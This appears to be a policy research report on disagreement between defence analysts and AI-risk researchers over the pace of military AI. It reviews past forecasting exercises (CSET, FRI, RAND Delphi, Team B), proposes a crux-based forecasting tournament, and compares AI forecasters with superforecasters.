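Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that their respondents' timelines are close to those of professional forecasters, and cite the AI Futures Project's model and the forecasting site Metaculus. But those forecasts are for different events from the one in the survey. The model was built to predict when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, which the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* defines as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. The Metaculus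 question is about a "weakly general" AI. Both could arrive well before a system that equals people in every domain, so similar dates would suggest that the respondents and the forecasters disagree.

IST and LEAP asked about catastrophes of different sizes, so their results can be compared in only one direction. IST asked about more than 10 million deaths, and LEAP about the deaths of more than 10% of humanity, which is over 800 million people. Any event that meets LEAP's threshold also meets IST's, so a consistent person can't give LEAP's event a higher probability. A quarter of IST's respondents gave the smaller catastrophe a probability of 10% or more, and most of the others gave it 1% to 5%. To be consistent, those in the 1% to 5% group must put the larger catastrophe at 5% or less, which is compatible with the 1% to 5% that LEAP's experts gave for 2050 under the slow and rapid scenarios.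 The surveys provide no good evidence that either group is more worried about mass death.

Most practitioners in IST's survey put the chance of extinction below 1% over 50 years, while the concerned group of committed AI-risk researchers in FRI's 2023 study gave a median of 20% for existential catastrophe by 2100. The dates and definitions differ, and FRI had picked that group for its high estimates, but neither is likely to explain a twentyfold difference. The practitioners seem to agree with the fast view about AI's future capabilities but not about the worst consequences.

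### Disagreement within each group

Whether practitioners and AI experts disagree more with each other than among themselves depends on the question. On AGI dates, IST's respondents were fairly united, since no more than a fifth gave a best guess after 2035. LEAP's median expert gave a date well after 2035, so the difference between the surveys seems larger than the spread among practitioners.

On loss of control, practitioners almost certainly differ more among themselves than their median differs from that of AI experts. The middle half of practitioners' answers ranged from 15% to 75%, a spread of 60 percentage points. Their median was 33%, so the experts' median would have to be above 93% for the gap between the groups to be larger. LEAP's published results have no matching question, but even the concerned participants in FRI's 2023 study gave far lower probabilities of catastrophe than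 that.

Practitioners were also split over whether reliable warning signs would precede AGI, with 39% confident that they would and 39% sceptical. On AI development, 29% leaned towards speed, 32% leaned towards safety and 38% wanted a balance. Two practitioners picked at random could easily disagree as strongly as a general and an AI-safety researcher.

AI experts are divided as well. In a secondhand account, *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, Bazir attributes 51% of the variance in LEAP's forecasts to disagreement among the experts. If that is right, an AI expert position on pace is nearly as hard to identify as a defence one.

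Some of this disagreement is about what AI capabilities would lead to, which can't be measured by asking people when AGI will arrive. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey that METR ran with FRI because people who accept the same measurements of AI's research ability still disagree about what they imply. They asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters what would happen to AI progress and to society given several hypothetical test results. Nobody has yet asked defence analysts and AI-risk researchers similar questions about armed forces in the same survey.

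## Earlier attempts to settle defence disputes through structured exchange

Researchers and officials have sometimes gone beyond surveying disagreements about defence and tried to settle them, either by breaking a dispute into smaller forecasts or by having experts work on one another's estimates. None of these exercises was about how fast AI will change military power. The closest took place in 2021, when the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, studied why informed people disagreed about relations between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley.

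### The 2021 trial on the Pentagon and Silicon Valley

In 2018, Google employees protested against the company's work for the US Department of Defense (DOD). People in the tech industry and the DOD have since disagreed about whether the two are growing closer. Their relationship affects how quickly American forces can adopt AI, because private companies build the leading models. Page (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement*, describes how the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried to turn the disagreement into questions that a crowd of forecasters could help answer.

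CSET recruited 17 "stakeholders" and deliberately looked for people with different views. They included Horowitz, who argues for the slow view, and Shanahan, the former director of the Pentagon's AI centre, along with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the defence company Anduril. This mix resembles the two sides of the pace dispute more closely than the participants in FRI's studies do. (The published list has 19 names, 13 marked as interviewees and 16 as survey respondents, so not everyone did both.)

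In the interviews, CSET asked people to describe the relationship and say what would make it better or worse. It also asked them to imagine that the relationship had turned out better or worse in five years than they expected, and to explain why. From the answers, CSET chose two measures of the relationship: contracts, and the Pentagon's access to technical talent. It also chose six factors that might affect it:

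- Chinese military aggression
- China's technological capabilities
- the strength of the US technology sector
- political polarisation in the United States
- public distrust of the military and government
- protests in Silicon Valley

Nobody can score a forecast of "Chinese military aggression", so CSET picked 19 metrics that partly captured the measures and factors. The metrics for aggression included the chance that China would fire on another country's vessel in the South China Sea within six months, and how often Japan's air force would respond to Chinese military aircraft.

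The 17 stakeholders then answered a survey. Ten expected the relationship to improve over five years, five expected no change and two expected it to get worse. They all said how each factor would affect the relationship and gave forecasts for the 19 metrics. For yes-or-no events, they gave a probability. For statistics with historical data, they chose one of five bands around a projection of the past trend. CSET then averaged the midpoints of the chosen bands, which makes the results look more exact than the original answers were.

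CSET also put the 19 metrics on Foretell, its public forecasting site, where many users were graduate students or professionals interested in technology and security. By 4 November 2021, 382 people had made more than 2,700 forecasts. Because crowds had done well in the IARPA tournament, Page treated the Foretell crowd as a reliable third party to arbitrate between the two cohorts.

The cohorts' forecasts differed significantly on three metrics, and each time the crowd sided with the less hopeful cohort.

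| Metric | More hopeful | Less hopeful | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans with only "some" or "very little" confidence in the military, 2024 | 28% | 31% | 31% |
| Annual revenue of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft, mid-2024 | $2.6 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| Annual value of those companies' DOD contracts, mid-2024 | $1.9 billion | $1.3–1.4 billion | $1.4 billion |

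With only 17 people and 19 metrics, some of these differences could be due to chance. If CSET used the usual 5% threshold for significance, it should have expected about one false positive even if the cohorts did not really differ. The crowd was also more hopeful than both cohorts on some other metrics. It gave a 25% chance that employees at a big technology company would protest over work for the Pentagon within a year, compared with 38% and 56% in the two cohorts.

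### Disagreeing about a forecast and about what a factor does

Page distinguishes two kinds of disagreement. In a forecast disagreement, people expect different things to happen, such as higher or lower revenue for technology companies. In a factor disagreement, they may expect the same thing but disagree about its effect.

The stakeholders mostly agreed on how different factors would affect the relationship between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley. For instance, 82% thought more Chinese aggression would bring the two closer together, and 76% thought more protests would drive them apart. They disagreed about the strength of the American technology sector. Four thought a stronger sector would improve the relationship, five thought it would harm it, and the rest expected little or no effect. All four who expected an improvement were in the more hopeful cohort, although this difference between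 the cohorts fell just short of statistical significance.

A crowd's forecast can help with a forecast disagreement but may make a factor disagreement worse. Suppose three people are judging whether the relationship will improve, and all three accept the crowd's 30% chance of a technology boom but change nothing else.

| Person | Chance of a boom | Improvement if boom | Improvement if no boom | Overall, before | Overall, after |
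|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 80% | 80% | 30% | 70% | 45% |
| Pessimist who doubts the boom | 20% | 80% | 30% | 40% | 45% |
| Pessimist who fears the boom | 80% | 30% | 80% | 40% | 65% |

The optimist and the first pessimist disagreed only about the forecast, so they no longer disagree once both accept the crowd's figure. The second pessimist had always agreed with the optimist about the boom. When both accept that it is unlikely, they swap positions and remain 20 points apart. Something similar happened in FRI's 2023 study with a question about very fast economic growth, a prospect that some participants found alarming and others reassuring.

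The metrics also left some of the divide unexplained. Although most stakeholders thought Chinese aggression would help the relationship, the more hopeful cohort did not consistently expect more aggression. For example, it gave a lower probability than the less hopeful cohort that China would seize a Taiwanese-held feature in the South China Sea within six months.

### What became of the stakeholders' views and the forecasts

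Page advised stakeholders to move towards the crowd where their forecasts were outliers, and then to reconsider their view of the whole relationship. He expected disagreement to fall if everyone did this. But he reports no second survey, so there is no evidence that anyone changed their mind. Moving towards the crowd would have reduced disagreement even if the crowd was wrong.

The results came out in December 2021, while the questions were still open, but some can now be checked against public records. In June 2024, Gallup found that 61% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military, which leaves at most 39% with less. The five technology companies reported combined revenue of about $1.7 trillion for the year to June 2024. On both metrics, the crowd had sided with the cohort that came closer, but both cohorts were far off. Their forecasts were only 3 percentage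 points and $0.3 trillion apart, while even the closer one missed by up to 8 points and about $0.6 trillion. The contracts metric is harder to check because CSET took the data from Bloomberg Government, a subscription service.

The metric closest to military AI was whether the United States would acknowledge, within a year, having used an autonomous drone to identify and attack a human target with lethal force. The more hopeful cohort gave this 7%, the less hopeful 16% and the crowd about 17%. The US government made no such acknowledgement, so this time the crowd was closer to the less accurate cohort. China did not seize a Taiwanese-held feature either, and the crowd's 8% was better than both cohorts' forecasts (13% and 21%). All the forecasts rated these events unlikely, so the fact that neither happened is weak evidence of who forecasts well.

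The trial also left out AI regulation, the Pentagon's culture and the obstacles facing companies new to defence work, which several stakeholders mentioned but CSET found difficult to measure. The slow view depends heavily on such barriers.

Written forecasts can be useful even if nobody changes sides. Soon after the stakeholders answered, new figures showed that investment in private technology companies had risen well above what any of them had expected. Page notes that people might not have noticed this surprise without the written forecasts.

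### Nuclear experts and superforecasters

FRI has compared superforecasters with defence specialists on the risk of nuclear war. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked both groups how likely it was that by 2045, a hundred years after the bombing of Hiroshima, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period.

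The researchers first interviewed 13 senior specialists to find nearer-term questions that might divide the field. In 2024 they ran two surveys, one on how a catastrophe might happen and one on policies to prevent it. Experts needed at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. To get a range of views, the researchers asked people to nominate two colleagues who would largely agree with them and two who would largely disagree. The median participant spent nine hours on the surveys.

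| Group | People | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| US public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

The median expert's estimate was five times the median superforecaster's, but the groups overlapped, with at least a quarter of the experts giving 1% or less. In the XPT, the nuclear experts' median for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was 8%, only twice the superforecasters' 4%. That smaller ratio is weak evidence that the XPT's discussions narrowed the gap, because only 12 nuclear experts answered and the question was about the death of a tenth of humanity. The 2024 participants answered surveys without debating each other, so the study can't show whether discussion would have narrowed their gap.

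Structured exchange helps to show where the two sides disagree. Williams and colleagues asked how likely various events were by 2030 and how much each would change the forecast probability of catastrophe. In the table, a multiplier of 2 means the event would double that probability.

| Event by 2030 | Experts: chance | Superforecasters: chance | Experts: multiplier | Superforecasters: multiplier |
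|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 500 deaths in a year in fighting between Russia and the US | 5% | 1.8% | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 19% | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 30% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Over 500 deaths in a year in fighting between India and Pakistan | 20% | 6.5% | 1.4 | 1.0 |

In CSET's terms, the groups had some large forecast disagreements about war but fairly similar views of what a war would do. Even so, learning whether these events happen would leave most of the gap. Take fighting between Russia and the United States, and treat each group's medians as one person's forecasts. The averaging rule from FRI's 2023 study gives their forecasts of catastrophe if there is no such fighting:

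- experts: (5 − 0.05 × 15.5) / 0.95 ≈ 4.4%
- superforecasters: (1 − 0.018 × 2.8) / 0.982 ≈ 1.0%

The gap would fall from 4 percentage points to about 3.5. As in the 2023 study of AI risk, much of the disagreement must come from something other than events in the next few years.

Ideological divisions in the field do not obviously explain it either. The two groups did not differ significantly in their views on the reliability of deterrence, the likelihood of escalation, the goal of disarmament or the danger that nuclear energy will spread nuclear weapons. However, the study included only 41 superforecasters, so the researchers could have missed a moderate difference.

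Members of the same group disagreed about how some events would affect the risk. The median participant would not change their forecast after an accidental nuclear detonation, but about 15% would lower theirs because they thought the shock might lead governments to reduce the danger. The median participant also would not change their forecast of nuclear catastrophe if missile submarines became easier to detect, which bears on OpenAI's thought experiment about undersea sensing. Easier detection could still alter the military balance, since a state could lose an advantage without nuclear war becoming more likely.

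The groups agreed more closely on what policy could achieve. The median expert thought six proposed measures, including a crisis communications network for nuclear-armed states, would together cut the risk by half, and the median superforecaster thought they would cut it by 42%.

The accuracy of the main forecasts will not be known until 2045, and earlier ones offer little guidance. Williams and colleagues cite a 2005 survey of 79 security experts whose median estimate was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack came, but that is only weak evidence against a 20% forecast. Good forecasters can also disagree wildly about such rare events. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes eight forecasters with excellent records who in March 2022 estimated the chance of dying in a Russian nuclear strike on London in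 the following month. The highest estimate was about four million times the lowest.

### RAND's Delphi exercise

In the early 1950s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, which worked mainly for the US Air Force, began testing how well groups of experts predict, according to *How to train your oracle* (Dayé, 2018). Their method became known as Delphi. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, the organisers send the group's answers back without names, and everyone answers again. Anonymity is meant to stop the most senior or forceful person from dominating.

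In the first exercise, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts to estimate, from a Soviet planner's position, how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple American arms production. They were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. According to Heise's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. Their final answers ranged from 167 to 360.

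In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer state that they devised the method to obtain the most reliable consensus among experts. Their experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to reduce US munitions output by a given amount, and nobody has ever been able to check the answer.

RAND therefore ran further experiments. In *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968), Dalkey found that opinions usually converged markedly over successive rounds. The CIA's *A Delphi Examination of Future Soviet Strategic Military Objectives* (1971) summarises another of his findings, that without relevant new facts the spread of estimates shrank but their average or median was no more accurate.

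Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. For any set of estimates,

average squared error of the individuals = squared error of the group's average + variance of the estimates.

Suppose the true number is 1,000 and five experts answer 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500, an average of 300. After several rounds they answer 280, 290, 300, 310 and 320. The variance has fallen from 20,000 to 200 and the experts look much surer, but their average is still 700 too low.

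An article on Delphi published by the U.S. Department of Defense mentions a RAND experiment in which experts gave better answers when the organisers supplied relevant information with the questions, but it warns that the choice of facts may introduce bias. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which RAND published, concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and lacked scientific validation. But a 1999 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two.

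The CIA used the method in 1970 and 1971, when its employees rated how much priority the Soviet Union would give various military improvements over the next 5 to 15 years. Their ratings converged between the first two rounds, and they put missile defence first. The results look mixed in hindsight. They ranked early warning highly, and Soviet archives confirm that Moscow made a concentrated effort on it in the 1970s. But they ranked hardening missile sites 21st out of 43 objectives, although protecting missiles against attack turned out to be a central aim of the Soviet programme.

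### Team B

In 1976, George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let outside experts challenge the agency's estimates of Soviet forces. The insiders became Team A and the outsiders Team B. According to the Los Angeles Times (1993), the outsiders had three panels, one each on Soviet air defences, missile accuracy, and strategy and objectives. The strategy panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became the best known.

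The exercise gave the outsiders the same intelligence data as the insiders, but it was far from an adversarial collaboration. Arms Control Wonk (2012) describes Team B's members as "outsiders not known for underestimating the Soviet threat". The team's own report, reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), says its task was to determine whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates suggested. A team with that task had little reason to find that the official view was right, or too alarmist. The two sides also did not agree in advance on what evidence would prove either of them wrong.

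Team B accused the CIA of consistently underestimating the Soviet threat. The charge had some basis, because American analysts in the 1960s had underestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would build. But Team B's own forecasts overestimated the threat. It expected perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and the Soviet Union built fewer than half that many.

Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, checked the American estimates against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Soviet defence official. One important question was missile accuracy, measured as the radius within which half the warheads land. Before Team B, US intelligence put this at about 470 metres for the first Soviet missiles whose warheads could each strike a separate target. Afterwards, official estimates moved towards Team B's position and generally assumed about 400 metres. The Soviet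 figures were 650 to 700 metres, so the revision had made the estimates less accurate.

American estimates also overstated the strength of Soviet missile silos, putting it at 5,000 pounds per square inch or more when the strongest could withstand only 1,500. By about 1980, US officials feared a "window of vulnerability" in which a Soviet first strike could destroy most American land-based missiles. Podvig calculates that by 1991 Soviet forces had barely reached the capability that American intelligence reported in the early 1980s. He also concludes that the Soviet programme was mainly meant to let missiles survive an attack and retaliate, though he doesn't claim that Soviet intentions were benign.

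The exercise did not end the wider dispute. Pipes made his case publicly in a 1977 essay on why the Soviet Union thought it could win a nuclear war. The supposed window of vulnerability became a political issue and helped justify new American missiles. The Senate Intelligence Committee examined how the two teams had worked but declined to judge which was right, and the evidence that could have settled the question was in Soviet files.

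### Agreement and accuracy

At RAND, the experts' estimates converged after they saw other people's numbers. After the Team B exercise, official estimates moved towards the views of a group of forceful critics. Neither shift showed that anyone had learned more about Soviet weapons. If defence analysts and AI-risk researchers finished an exercise with closer forecasts, organisers would need to know why before treating the change as progress.

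A disagreement that remains after an exercise may still be easier to deal with. CSET's stakeholders could in principle settle their argument about the value of Pentagon contracts by waiting until 2024 and looking up the figure. No such figure would show whether a stronger technology industry makes companies more willing to work with the armed forces or less dependent on their money. To make progress on that question, they would have to explain how they expect the effect to work and look for evidence of each step.

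## What a tournament on the pace of military AI would have to look like

Nobody appears to have run a tournament in which defence analysts and AI-risk researchers forecast how fast AI will change military power. The nearest recent exercise was a three-hour workshop in 2025, described in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. Six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming someone in the United States builds one by 2035. The forecasters' average was 28% and the policy experts' was 40%. Participants gave a 46% chance that the armed forces or intelligence agencies would control the project if the government did lead it.

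The workshop discussion changed few estimates. Participants' initial forecasts statistically explained 90% of the variation in their final ones. That figure alone doesn't rule out convergence, since it would be 100% if everyone had moved exactly halfway towards the group's average. But the organisers also judged that the workshop had little effect. An afternoon's discussion is therefore unlikely to do much to narrow the dispute over the pace of military AI.

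The organisers had also given participants data on 35 past American innovations. The government led 23% of the earlier AI developments, 57% of the technologies with both civilian and military uses, and 78% of the megaprojects. A forecaster who starts from past cases must first decide which of these groups AI belongs to, and much of the dispute over pace is about that choice.

### How the pace dispute differs from the extinction dispute

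| Feature | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Pace of military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time until an answer | Most of a century | Perhaps five to ten years |
| Visible progress | Few agreed signs | Deployments, budgets, new units |
| Disagreement about the next few years | Explained little of the gap | Probably more important, but unmeasured |
| Secrecy | Mostly in AI companies | In companies and governments |
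| Decisive test | Nobody would survive to score it | War between great powers, which is rare |
| Definition | Fairly clear | Contested |
| Interests at stake | Careers and reputations | Also budgets, commands and contracts |

The shorter horizon is the clearest advantage. Questions that resolve by 2030 would test much of the *AI 2027* scenario, but would test the slow view less well. If the change had not come by 2030, that would count against the earliest dates but would still be consistent with a forecast of 2036.

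Outsiders can also observe some fielding. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September 2026 that up to 2 million people a week were using GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for frontier models, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. He estimated that perhaps 80,000 people in the department had used AI before. Such fast adoption is evidence against the idea that the Pentagon always takes years to adopt software. But a weekly user may only be drafting memos, so forecasters can infer little from the figure about whether units fight better.

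A larger disagreement about near-term events would also help, because a crux can narrow the gap between two sides only if they expect different answers to it. The published scenarios suggest that they do, but the surveys suggest that many defence officials who work on AI already expect rapid progress. Organisers would therefore have to check whether the two sides differ.

Secrecy would make many good questions hard to resolve. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven technology companies for classified work, including operational planning and weapons targeting, according to *البنتاغون يعزز ترسانته الرقمية بشراكات سرية*, a report in the Saudi newspaper Okaz. Participants with security clearances might know how well such systems work but be unable to tell the others. If organisers relied on public statements, participants would also have to forecast what governments would admit,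 as when CSET asked whether the United States would acknowledge an autonomous drone attack.

Organisers would also have to define each system by what it can do, because official names can mislead. President Trump directed the federal government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate. If a question asked only whether the Pentagon would field superintelligence by 2030, an office chatbot given that label could make the answer yes.

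Many potential participants also have a stake in the answer. Stanley called a slowdown "unilateral disarmament". According to Financial Express' *What is Autowarcom?*, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Its staff will have reason to argue that autonomous weapons are transforming war, while officers who command aircraft carriers have the opposite incentive. AI companies want contracts, and AI-risk researchers raise money by pointing to the danger.

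Dissent can also be risky. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge ruled in August 2026 that the administration had illegally retaliated against it. Officials and company employees would probably forecast more honestly if organisers published only group results. Participants would still need to know something about one another's backgrounds, since anonymous usernames were one of the complaints about the XPT.

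### A worked example

Suppose an analyst puts the chance that AI will decisively shift the balance between two great powers by 2035 at 10%, and a researcher puts it at 60%. They consider a crux that will resolve by 2030.

| | Analyst | Researcher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the crux happens | 20% | 70% | 50 points |
| Ultimate question, now | 10% | 60% | 50 points |
| Ultimate question, if the crux happens | 30% | 75% | 45 points |
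| Ultimate question, if it doesn't | 5% | 25% | 20 points |

Both people's forecasts are consistent:

- analyst: 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10
- researcher: 0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 25 = 60

Their probabilities for the crux average 45%, so the expected gap is 0.45 × 45 + 0.55 × 20 = 31.25 points. The crux would therefore remove 18.75 points, or three-eighths of the disagreement. The best crux in FRI's 2023 study removed about one point of the 22.7 that separated its typical pair. This invented pair does better because they are 50 points apart on the crux and both would change their forecasts a lot when they learned the answer.

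Each expects the other's forecast to move, on average, towards their own. Using the analyst's probabilities, the researcher's forecast should fall on average from 60% to 35% (0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × 25 = 35). Using the researcher's probabilities, the analyst's forecast should rise on average from 10% to 22.5%. Both therefore have a reason to agree to the test, which organisers could point out when recruiting.

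If the crux happens, 45 of the 50 points remain, so most of the expected narrowing comes from the case where it doesn't. That narrowing also depends on people knowing how they would react, and FRI's participants often seemed not to know. If each person moved only half as far as they predicted, the researcher would go to 67.5% or 42.5%, and the analyst to 20% or 7.5%. The expected gap would then be about 40.6 points, so the crux would narrow it by only half as much as their predictions implied.

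### An ultimate question and four cruxes

To turn a change in the balance of power into something that resolves, organisers could ask: *By 31 December 2035, will AI have decisively shifted the military balance between the United States and China?*

A panel of nine would resolve the question using one fixed scenario, an attempted Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Each member would estimate the invasion's chance of success with the forces of the day, and its chance if neither side had any AI system introduced after 2026. The question would resolve as yes if the median difference, in either direction, was at least 30 percentage points. For example, if the median member thought the newer AI cut China's chances from 60% to 25%, the difference would be 35 points and the question would resolve as yes.

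This rule separates AI's effect from other causes, such as shipbuilding. It also ignores changes that help both sides equally, as drone guidance may have done in Ukraine. But the panel would be estimating something nobody can observe, and its members could differ as much as the forecasters do. To test this, organisers could give two separate panels the same evidence on today's forces before the tournament starts. If their medians were 25 points apart, the 30-point threshold would mean little. The scenario also leaves out the nuclear balance, which would need its own question.

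The candidate cruxes follow the path from capability to fielding to effect.

| Stage | Event | How it would resolve |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | By the end of 2028, AI speeds up algorithmic research at a leading company tenfold | A controlled trial, or an expert panel |
| Fielding | By the end of 2029, US forces have deployed at least three new types of lethal autonomous weapon | The Pentagon's reports to Congress |
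| Effect in combat | By the end of 2030, weapons that choose their own targets cause a quarter of one army's casualties over a year of war | Estimates by two independent bodies |
| Effect on planning | By the end of 2030, the Pentagon halves or cancels a planned purchase of crewed ships, submarines or aircraft because of AI-enabled threats | Budget documents |

The test for the capability question comes from the 2025 workshop. Some research teams would work for ten weeks without any AI released after 2022, others would work for one week with the new system, and judges who did not know which teams had used it would compare the results. The organisers conceded that nobody may ever run such a trial, in which case a panel of AI experts would decide from the available evidence. Much of that evidence would belong to companies with a commercial interest in the verdict. The question might also fail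 as a crux, because analysts who expected rapid progress, as the officials in IST's survey do, would give it about the same probability as the researchers would.

Organisers could resolve the question about autonomous weapons using the annual reports that Congress requires until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defence authorisation act). The reports go to congressional committees, so organisers would need a committee's help to learn the answer if the Pentagon did not publish it. They would also have to copy the Pentagon's present definition of an autonomous weapon into the question, in case it later changed.

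Two related sources are poor measures of the pace of military AI. The Pentagon may waive its review of an autonomous weapon for an urgent military need, but it must notify Congress within 30 days. A year without waivers could mean that nothing was ready, or that the ordinary review had become fast. The Pentagon must also assess its major AI systems by January 2028. But Basumallik and colleagues note that the assessment covers only systems with at least 500 users a year and excludes those still in research, so it could miss a powerful tool that a few dozen targeting officers use.

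The combat question has the weakest evidence. Financial Express cites Reuters figures that drones have caused an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, but people pilot most drones, and a wreck rarely shows whether a person or the drone chose the target. The warring governments would also supply much of the data. A "yes" requires a suitable war, so a "no" might mean only that there wasn't one. The two sides could interpret even a clear "yes" differently, since a researcher may see it as proof of rapid change and an analyst may see it as another way to fight a long war of attrition.

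The planning question is the most promising. It can resolve in peacetime, and it requires an institution to give up something it wants, which is harder to fake than an announcement. A slow-view analyst would probably think such a cancellation unlikely and be impressed if it happened. The question's weakness is that governments cancel weapons for many reasons and may not give the true one. Organisers could require that officials name the threat in an official document, but they would still be measuring officials' beliefs, which can be wrong. In the "window of vulnerability" episode, American officials planned new missiles around a threat they had overestimated.

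A small pilot would show which of these questions to include. Ten people from each side could give their probability for each crux and their two conditional forecasts. Organisers would then drop any question if the sides agreed on its probability or if its answer would move their forecasts in opposite directions. They should also ask about combinations of cruxes, which FRI did not do. Four yes-or-no cruxes have 16 possible sets of answers, too many for most people to consider carefully, but asking about fielding and planning together needs only four forecasts.

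### Who could judge the answers

A tournament like this needs a panel to decide how questions resolve. Its members would have to come from outside the Pentagon and the AI companies, which have too much at stake. Each side of the dispute could nominate three people before any forecasting began, and those six could choose three more, for a panel of nine. Retired officers and former officials would be natural candidates if they had no current defence or AI contracts. A few members would need security clearances to check whether the public evidence was badly misleading, and they could report only whether it was.

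Organisers might also want an outside forecast to compare with the two sides' forecasts. CSET used its public crowd for this in the trial on the Pentagon and Silicon Valley. AI systems are now a serious alternative. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents forecasts by experts and Metaculus users alongside those of three commercial AI forecasters, and includes the AI systems' reasons. The forecasts have different dates, and only six events have expert figures. A defence tournament should collect every forecast on the same day, so that forecasters who have seen later news don't appear to have better judgement.

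### How AI forecasters compare with the best people

By late 2026 the best AI systems were about as accurate as top human forecasters on ordinary short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a test called ForecastBench, which draws questions from public statistics and prediction markets. FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026 several systems had scores that FRI could not statistically distinguish from those of superforecasters. One, from Cassi AI, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

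In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs placed second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times. *Telling the Future's Tetlock Among the Machines (2026)*, by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, treats such cups as more like exhibition matches than strict comparisons.

In a stricter contest, reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters at Metaculus still finished ahead of the ten best bots, but by only 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time, so the lead is no evidence of greater skill. However, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

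Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) makes the case for human forecasters. ForecastBench compares new AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in July 2024, working mostly alone and seldom updating their answers. Superforecasters do better in teams that discuss and revise their forecasts. FRI acknowledges that its comparison grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also points out that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given, so AI systems may partly be copying the people who trade in those markets.

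Good Judgment's other main evidence comes from a *Financial Times* test on decisions by the US central bank. An AI system did about as well as the market, and Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market. Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at first below 90%. The difference is about 0.01 in Brier score on a single event. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its complaint about the old comparison is sound.

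None of these contests resembles the pace dispute, which depends on conditional forecasts, distant dates and AI progress itself. According to an autumn 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, based on conversations with FRI staff, FRI had tested AI systems about a year earlier and found them significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The systems did not seem to fully understand the concept. FRI's staff expected gradual improvement and still thought the systems were worse than top superforecasters, but they had no current measurement. To get better evidence, FRI is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

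AI forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI, as people have. The post lists among their failures a forecast from summer 2026, when leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Telling a system to reason like an AI-risk researcher doesn't solve the problem either, because FRI's staff said it then raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what the view implies. An AI is therefore a poor substitute for participants from either side.

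A better use of an AI system is to search for cruxes. It can forecast hundreds of combinations of events with little effort, and people can then examine the few that look informative. It should not decide how questions resolve, because some leading models come from companies that sell to the Pentagon, and a ruling that one such company's products had transformed war would persuade few sceptics. Juliette Kayyem, a former homeland security official, told the Harvard Kennedy School audience that she wanted predictive tools to take her up to the point of decision and a person to be responsible for what follows.

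### Whether probability is the right language

The whole design assumes that participants can express their views as probabilities. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a CSET paper, objects that probability suits randomness, while the uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance. He illustrates the difference with a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides. One has a star, two are blank, and the other three are unknown. Three reasonable questions about rolling a star have different answers:

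- How strong is the evidence that a star will come up? One side in six certainly has a star, so the answer is 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief.
- How far could a star still be possible? Only two sides are certainly blank, so the answer is 4/6. He calls this Plausibility.
- What is the probability? One of the three sides seen has a star, so a reasonable estimate is 1/3.

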